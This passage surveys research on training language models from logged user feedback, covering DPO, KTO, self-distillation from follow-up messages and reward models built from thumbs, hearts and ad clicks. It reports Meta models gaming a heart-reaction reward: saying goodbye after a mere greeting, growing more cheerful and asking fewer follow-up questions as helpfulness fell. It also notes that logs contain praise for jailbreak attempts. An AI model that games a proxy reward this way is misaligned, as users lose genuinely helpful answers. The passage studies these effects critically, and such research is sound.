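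DPO often makes even the preferred reply less likely. The loss depends only on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, so it still falls if the preferred reply becomes ten times rarer and the rejected one a hundred times rarer. The lost probability may go to replies that no user has rated. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected replies. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is worse when the rejected reply was already unlikely, as an older model's replies often are. The lost probability then tends to go to words the model already overuses, which can make it repeat itself.

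The usual remedy is to fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies before DPO begins, so that it is more likely to produce similar replies. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested it on pairs collected for a different family of models. Plain DPO learned slowly and unstably, and fine-tuning first fixed much of that. The drawback for a company replacing its assistant is that this step teaches the new model to write like the old one.

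### Learning from single thumbs

Most logged feedback, like the tenant's thumbs-down, does not come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such data and named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. With *r* = ln(*p* / *q*), the loss for one reply is

thumbs-up: *w*₁ / (1 + e^(β(*r* − *z*)))

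thumbs-down: *w*₂ / (1 + e^(β(*z* − *r*)))

The reference point *z* estimates how far the new model as a whole has moved from the reference model. A liked reply reduces the loss only if its probability has grown by more than *z*, so a change that alters everything at once doesn't help. Engineers can adjust *w*₁ and *w*₂ to compensate when one kind of rating outnumbers the other. If a log has ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down.

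KTO learns little from replies whose probability has already moved far from the reference model's in either direction. This offers some protection against false or careless ratings, since a liked reply that the model keeps making less likely may well have the wrong label. It can also make KTO ignore difficult but correct feedback. KTO doesn't filter out old replies, however, because *r* is 0 for every reply at the start of training, as in DPO. The thumbs-down on the tenant's long summary therefore counts in full at that point, even if the new model hardly ever writes such long summaries.

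In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one test on Mistral-7B, the researchers kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. An automatic judge preferred the KTO model's replies to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margin of error was almost four points each way, so KTO seems to have done about as well with much less data. But the researchers created the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings artificially by splitting up pairs of replies, which avoided most of the problems with real ratings, such as users who click only when annoyed.

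Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, identify a further weakness of training on pairs. DPO trains the new model to make one old reply less likely even when both are better than what it writes, and to make one more likely even when both are worse. Their method gives each reply a fixed target probability, based on how its score ranks among replies that the reference model writes to the same prompt. This prevents good replies from becoming less likely together. A thumbs-up alone doesn't provide that rank, so the method needs a reward model to score the comparison replies.

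### Old replies against fresh ones

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a careful early comparison to test how much it matters in practice who wrote the replies. They trained one group of models directly on a fixed set of reply pairs, using a close relative of DPO. For the other group, they used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then judged new pairs that each model wrote during its own training. They used a larger preference model, in place of human judges, to evaluate which models had turned out better.

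Training on fresh replies worked better than training on fixed pairs on all four datasets when the researchers compared models that had moved equally far from their starting point. The gap was widest for summarising and helpfulness. The models trained on fixed pairs learned to pick the better reply 60% to 70% of the time, but this did little to improve their own replies. The preferred replies also became less likely during training, as the theory suggests.

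To find the cause, the researchers saved every fresh pair from a successful run, shuffled them and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. On most datasets the copy did hardly any better than models trained on the original pairs, because it was given exactly the same replies as the successful model but at the wrong points in training. A little shuffling did no harm, so replies can be slightly out of date. Pairs written by the best finished model didn't help much. The most useful pairs included at least one reply from the model at the start of its training.

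This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse an old log, but the experiment had limits. Most of the models had only 770 million parameters, and the gap narrowed somewhat in larger ones. Tang and colleagues also used simulated preferences throughout.

In a later study, *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that fresh replies are sometimes the worse choice. They trained five models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either fixed replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or fresh replies from the model itself. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so only the replies differed. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

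| Model | Start | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then fresh | Fresh, then fixed | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Llama-3, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and preferences, improved more with fresh replies than with fixed ones in both rounds, and three times as much in the first. Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning, and in its first round the fixed replies helped more than twice as much as its own. After that, fresh replies worked much better. The three weakest models gained more from fixed replies throughout, although Phi-2 and Pythia improved so little that their results are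 weaker evidence.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples of what people like, because it seldom writes good replies itself. Once it writes well, it gains more from training on comparisons between its own best replies. They also propose a test for choosing between the two kinds of data. A preference model compares the fixed replies with those of the model being trained, which should train on the fixed replies if they win more often. The test gave the right answer in most cases but failed for Zephyr after a round on fresh replies.

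The fixed replies in this study came from a public dataset, not from an earlier version of the same assistant, and no users were involved. A company's new model will often resemble Llama-3 by the time it is nearly finished, since it should write better replies than the version it replaces. Just after pre-training, it may be more like Zephyr, and training on its predecessor's best replies could help before it starts training on its own. Training in that order still carries some risk. When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another method of learning from pairs, Llama-3's win rate rose to 28.9% on fixed replies and then fell to 12.7% on fresh ones.

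## Learning from what users wrote next

Suppose someone types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." If the user clicks thumbs-down, training makes the whole reply less likely, including the "YES", which was right. If the user instead types "I said YES or NO only", the message shows that the mistake was adding words after "YES".

Users write such messages much more often than they click. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. About 27% of the messages returned to an earlier request with a clarification or other feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for clearer signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn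 conversations. Conversations with complaints outnumbered those with signs of satisfaction by more than two to one.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the detail in a complaint helps a model correct its answer. They planted an error in good answers to hard technical questions, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a message about the error. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

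| Message about the error | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row roughly matches the information in a thumbs-down. For Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models, an explanation of the fix helped three times as much as that. But these models only revised answers on the spot, while a company wants its next model to get the answer right the first time.

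### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn a model's ability to revise into a training signal. Their method uses the conversation so far, the reply and the user's next message. The model first calculates the probability of each token in the reply, given the conversation and the tokens before it. The software then adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and the model calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new reply. The signal for each token is

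ln(*h* / *p*)

where *p* is the token's probability without the follow-up and *h* is its probability in hindsight, with the follow-up in the prompt. Training then makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely when the model sees the original prompt alone.

With invented probabilities, the yes-or-no example might look like this.

| Token | *p* | *h* | ln(*h* / *p*) |
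|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

The comma gets nearly all the penalty, because the reply should have stopped there. The last words get almost none, since they follow naturally once the model has begun the sentence. "YES" becomes slightly more likely.

Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method self-distillation because the model is trained to match its own probabilities when the follow-up is in its prompt. The method also works when users change the subject. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the follow-up hardly changed the probabilities, so training on it would have little effect. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words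 such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative values.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's unspoken satisfaction. One assumption is that the model follows Bayes' rule and favours replies that would make the user's next message more likely. This fits complaints badly, because people are much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a full sentence than after a bare "YES", so Bayes' rule would favour the reply that caused the complaint. In practice the method depends on the model using the message as guidance, and the evidence for it is experimental.

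### Training on WildChat

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained user feedback. These conversations included around 50,000 replies that the user followed up on. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the hard prompts in ArenaHard cover mathematics and coding.

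| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
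| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B had both the biggest gain and the clearest loss. Qwen3-8B improved on everything, and the Olmo models changed little. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can already interpret follow-ups reliably, which would explain some of this pattern.

The method is meant for a model's own replies, but the replies in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the training was off-policy. The public logs don't include those models' probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without importance weights, and they describe the resulting objective as biased. Some of the training must have gone into discouraging sentences that Qwen or Olmo would rarely write. The training signal was still up to date, because the new model rescored the old replies and could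 give individual words lower scores.

That ability to disagree seems to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. The choice of conversations also mattered. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its score on ArenaHard's hard prompts fell slightly.

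The researchers tested the on-policy version only with simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, and it also judged the results. After 200 interactions, Qwen3-8B preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 95% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the trained model soon adapted. But a simulated user who complains clearly and consistently about one thing is much easier to learn from than a real user.

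### Turning complaints into pairs

Another approach uses a complaint to produce a better reply, then trains on the original and improved replies with DPO. Shi and colleagues did this, as did *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their designs differ mainly in who writes the replies.

| Design | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | GPT-4, told what the user wanted | ChatGPT's original |
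| WildFeedback, on-policy version | The new model, told what the user wanted | The new model, not told |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Llama 3.1, shown the follow-up | Llama 3.1, not shown it |
| DRIFT | The current model, shown the complaint | ChatGPT's original |

In WildFeedback, GPT-4 checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision. It then summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers, and writes a new reply using that summary as an instruction. It is also told to keep the reply safe, because some users want harmful content. This process produced 20,281 pairs.

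Training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. However, most of that gain didn't depend on users' complaints. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged for prompts from UltraFeedback, and it reached 32.5%. LLaMA 3 did two points better with the complaints than without them, and Qwen 2 did one point worse. The complaints helped more consistently when each model wrote its own pairs, adding between 1.3 and 4.3 points.

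*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* keeps WildChat's user messages but replaces ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing. The users' follow-ups therefore respond to replies that are no longer there. If a user asked ChatGPT for more detail and Llama's reply was already detailed, revising Llama's reply to follow that request may well make it worse. The researchers used a reward model to discard revisions that scored below the original Llama replies, along with other low-quality pairs. This filtering raised the gain on their main test from 2.5 points to 23.4.

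They also compared these rewrites with replies that Llama wrote from scratch, without seeing the follow-up. On a test built around the tastes of individual WildChat users, the model trained with follow-ups won 52.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT's original replies, and the model trained without them won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to particular users, they scored 35.2% and 34.7%. So the follow-ups taught the model something about what these users liked, but hardly improved its answers to other people's questions. A separate method, in which a reward model picked the best and worst of 64 new replies, reached about 77% on AlpacaEval whether or not the reward model was given the user's preferences.

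DRIFT uses the reply that annoyed the user as the rejected one, and the current model writes a new preferred reply in every round of training. Wang and colleagues chose this design because complaints are much more common than praise. They started with 491 cases in which a user was unhappy with one reply and happy with the next, then trained on about 11,000 complaints.

After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for length, so longer replies account for much of that gain. SPIN, an older method that treats the earlier model's replies that users liked as preferred and the new model's own as rejected, lowered the WildBench score to 37.9.

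It is less clear that DRIFT learns much from what users wrote. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model as it wrote the preferred replies, the results changed only slightly. The method also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where the rejected replies came from a dataset and no user had complained. It may work mainly because it compares a capable model's fresh replies with weaker old ones. If so, it could help less when the old replies come from a recent version that is nearly as good as the new one. The method also does not check that the fresh reply is better.

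### When the complaint makes things worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, directly tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They collected replies that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, either from scratch or after being shown the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. For comparison, they also trained on replies written from scratch for randomly chosen conversations. These are the results for WildChat.

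| Training replies | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second public collection, it hurt on WildBench again, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. On WildBench, choosing conversations that contained complaints was no better than choosing them at random.

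Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease and then adds that it should be in Spanish. The improved reply is a Spanish summary, and training on it as the answer to the first request teaches the model to use Spanish when nobody has asked for it. Self-distillation carries the same risk, because the Spanish words look better once the follow-up is taken into account.

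Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to sort complaints from real conversations. It classified only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. A company could use such messages to personalise an assistant, but they are poor evidence of how it should treat everyone.

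Software also misses many complaints. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Praise is a problem too, because users in these logs often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. Many of the praised replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from attempts to get around safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation can't by itself distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT for this kind of harm and found no rise in toxic replies or successful attacks, but DRIFT doesn't use replies that users liked, apart from its 491 starting cases.

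Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute that follow-ups are too noisy to be useful, arguing that the AI judges in these studies overlook real corrections. They tested judges on pairs of revisions in which the one made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected one in 55% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real conversations. Judges tended to miss the errors that models couldn't correct without feedback, and to reward changes of style instead.

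The 34% is uncertain because a model also judged which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Still, the planted errors show that a judge can miss a useful correction, which may have hidden some of the benefit in earlier studies. Such misses probably don't explain all of Mistral's 20-point drop on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but haven't tested that.

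### Agents that get one comment per task

Feedback is even scarcer for AI agents, which carry out tasks using files and software tools. A user may comment once on a finished spreadsheet and move on. In that comment, the user can explain what was wrong without identifying which of its many steps the agent should have done differently.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proposes letting the agent practise a task after the user has commented on its first attempt. The system saves a copy of the files before each task, so the agent can later try it seven more times in separate copies, without seeing the comment. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the first attempt and the comment into a list of grading criteria, and scores the new attempts against it. Reinforcement learning then favours the attempts that scored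 above the group's average. Because the current model makes all seven, the training stays close to on-policy even though the user judged a different attempt.

The researchers tested this on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, with another AI playing the user. The table shows how Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, scored on new tasks after training.

| Training | Research tasks | Office tasks |
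|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the single judged attempt | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Seven further attempts, scored by the model | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The extra attempts also worked better than self-distillation on the research tasks, even when self-distillation used the same seven attempts. Grading criteria based on the task description alone produced a weaker agent than criteria that also drew on the first attempt and the user's comment. After a short training run, this was true even when 80% of the comments were misleading, so much of the benefit may come from seeing what the agent did, whatever the user thought of it. The simulated user also had a detailed marking scheme for every task and always returned a numerical score, which is more than most people would give an assistant.

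## Reward models trained on user reactions

Training directly on logged feedback teaches a model about particular old replies. A user-signal model uses the same logs to learn what kinds of reply tend to get a good reaction, so it can also score replies that no user has seen. For example, if users have often clicked thumbs-down on summaries longer than they asked for, the user-signal model can give a low score to an overlong lease summary written by the new model. The replies used in training are then on-policy, even though the feedback is old. However, each score is only a prediction, and training tends to find the replies that the user-signal model overrates.

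Training reward models on user reactions predates today's assistants. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes a system that people talked to through Amazon's Echo speakers and could score from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. The team trained a reward model on 4,340 scored conversations, then used its predictions to train the part of the chatbot that chose between candidate replies. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' real scores. The dataset was small, and a score could depend on the user's mood or on how well the device had understood them. The team also excluded conversations without a score, which they say introduced a significant bias, because people who disliked the chatbot may have stopped talking to it without leaving a score.

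### Losses for single reactions and for pairs

A heart or thumbs-up either appears or doesn't, and the usual loss for predicting such an outcome is binary cross-entropy:

−[*y* × ln *s* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *s*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and *s* is the predicted probability of a reaction. If the model predicts 0.2, the loss is 1.61 when the user reacts and 0.22 when they don't. Over many similar replies, the average loss is lowest when *s* equals the share of them that got the reaction.

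When someone has chosen between two replies to the same prompt, engineers normally use the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians:

ln(1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. InstructGPT's reward model used this loss, and DPO applies it to implied rewards.

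Only the gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and scores for different prompts can't safely be compared. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they looked for prompts that Meta's character model handled badly. They first chose prompts whose replies had the lowest average scores, but longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic prompts came up four times too often. The team switched to prompts whose replies differed most in score.

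With binary cross-entropy, a reward model can learn to predict reactions from the type of conversation alone, as Meta's team saw in its character chats. Training on pairs of replies prevents this because both replies in a pair belong to the same conversation.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took a public Anthropic dataset of reply pairs, randomly removed one reply from each, and labelled the other good or bad according to the annotator's choice. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full dataset, and the gap narrowed with more data. But this was easier than learning from real hearts, which are much more common in some conversations than in others. Because the researchers removed replies at random, every prompt was equally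 likely to keep its good reply or its bad one, so recognising the type of conversation didn't help the model predict the label.

### Predicting love reactions

For their main study, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's AI assistant would give a reply a heart. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave it the latest prompt and reply, along with up to ten turns of conversation. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so instead of sampling at random, the team put together a million examples of which 10% had hearts.

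Wang, Zhang and Wang prove in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* that when one outcome is very rare, the precision of a fitted model depends on how many examples of that outcome are in its training data. Engineers can therefore discard most of the common examples with little loss of precision, provided that those they keep still far outnumber the rare ones.

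The resampling makes the scores too high. In live use, 999 messages got no heart for every one that did, but the training data had only nine. This made the odds of a heart 111 times higher in training, so dividing the predicted odds by 111 gives the real odds. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111, or a chance of about 0.9%.

| Score | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
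| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction never changes which of two replies ranks first, because a higher score always means a higher chance of a heart. But it can change which of two versions has the higher average. Suppose every reply from version A scores 0.5, while half of version B's replies score 0.05 and half score 0.9. Version A has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.475, but version B should get about four times as many hearts.

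Han and colleagues compared versions of the assistant by their average scores and don't mention a correction, but the averages closely tracked users' reactions. The team gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, then compared their average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions seen in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Meta removed the numbers from the published chart, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the versions were.

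The evidence on individual replies is less clear. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, a randomly chosen reply with a heart outscored a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model may have succeeded partly by recognising affectionate chats. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

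### Correcting for silence

The love model treats no reaction as dislike, but a reply gets a heart only if the user likes it and also bothers to react. If 60% of users like a reply and 1% of those react, 0.6% of users give it a heart. If only 30% like another reply but 4% of those react, it gets hearts from 1.2%, so a model that predicts reactions will rank the reply that fewer users like higher.

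Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose estimating the two probabilities separately. Let *a* be the chance that a user likes the reply and *b* the chance that they would react if they did. If there is no reaction, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

*a* × (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a* × *b*)

For the first reply above, this is still about 60%, because silence provides almost no evidence when so few people react. Training then counts the silent case as 60% positive instead of wholly negative, and updates the estimates of *a* and *b* as it proceeds.

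The researchers tested the method on three public datasets by hiding some of the positive ratings, as if those users had liked the reply but not reacted. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 15% when it counted a missing reaction as a dislike. On the other two datasets, the figure rose from 12% to 31% and from 55% to 79%. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted.

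The method probably wouldn't work as well on real hearts. The reaction rate in a log depends on *a* multiplied by *b*, so a low rate could mean that people disliked the reply or that they seldom react to anything. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated these probabilities correctly. Even in the hardest test, 10% of satisfied users reacted, whereas hearts appear on 0.1% of all messages in Meta's assistant.

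### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

A model trained only to earn hearts could become charming but unhelpful, so Han and colleagues combined the love model with two other reward models. One predicted which reply annotators would find more helpful, and the other was trained on annotators' judgements to detect unsafe replies. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

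Each reward had its own prompts. The helpfulness prompts included instructions and reasoning problems, the safety prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, and the love prompts came from the live assistant. In each round, the model generated four replies to a prompt, the reward model for that set scored them, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

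The weights therefore applied to separate tasks rather than combining three scores for the same reply. The helpfulness model could improve the assistant's general habits, but it was not used to rank replies to love prompts, so a warm goodbye could rank above a useful answer if its love score was higher.

### What happened in the live test

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table shows results from both this live test and the team's offline tests.

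| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts would produce about 1,000 hearts at the original rate, 1,097 at the middle weight and 1,280 at the highest. The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases are roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. But Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

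According to the paper, helpfulness fell by 4% at the middle weight and 16% at the highest. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The gaps between the scores are more informative, and they indicate a real but moderate loss. For a typical pair of replies, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

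The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already given the most.

The model also learned to say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, replies contained "bye" about four times as often as before, and the model sometimes said it turn after turn to someone who had typed only "ok" or gibberish. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at the middle weight, but the use of "bye" had nearly tripled at that weight. In one of their examples from that version, the model wishes the user a wonderful day just after the user has said hello.

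Farewells scored well because people often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The love model learned this association, but it could not distinguish hearts given for the goodbye itself from hearts given for the conversation before it.

The same habit probably explains why both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A question at the end of a reply invites another message, whereas users tend to send hearts when they have nothing more to say. Many such questions are filler, like asking how else the assistant can help, and users may not miss them. But in another of the paper's examples, the original and love-trained versions both offer to talk with an unhappy user, and only the original ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The love-trained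 version ends with reassurance and a list of resources.

Farewells alone can't explain the 28% rise in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and these still got hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2%. Other farewells, such as "take care", would add to this, but the warmer tone probably caused most of the increase.

The love model had correctly predicted that these versions would get more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of what Meta wanted, so a more accurate predictor of hearts might have rewarded the same behaviour.

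Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high love score only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they have not tried this. A goodbye to someone who is leaving could qualify, but a goodbye in answer to a greeting should not, even if its love score is high. This would depend on the helpfulness model giving needless farewells low scores, and on a threshold strict enough to exclude them without also excluding ordinary small talk.

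### When the score rises and the users don't follow

In Meta's character chats, a reward model failed to predict how users would respond to version 12. On conversations from users, it scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which suggested a large improvement. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the share of people using the characters on a given day barely changed, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

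Partly because of this failure, they used predicted user reactions only to help rank several new replies to a recent prompt, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. The best reply becomes a fine-tuning example if its score is high enough. Choosing from only a few replies limits how far a mistaken score can push the model. If the model writes four replies to each prompt, a phrase that appears in one reply in a thousand can appear in at most about four of every thousand chosen replies. Han and colleagues also chose from four replies, but repeated the process over about 10,000 training steps, so small pushes could add up.

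### A reward based on clicks

Companies can also train a reward model on measured results instead of users' opinions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model of this kind for a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. Before the tool existed, advertisers had often tested several texts of their own with the same image and audience. The researchers turned the results into about 7 million pairs of ad versions that differed only in their text, and treated the version with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred one.

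They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They had also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. Even the better model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the click-through rates were noisy. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per version, but at that minimum, a text with a true rate of 3.3% would beat one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time.

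The team then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a KL penalty and a penalty for long text. The reward model, which had learned from ads written by people, was now scoring text written by Llama 2. The scores kept rising, but after a while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data to choose a version from before this happened.

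Meta tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Half got AdLlama, and half got a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small.

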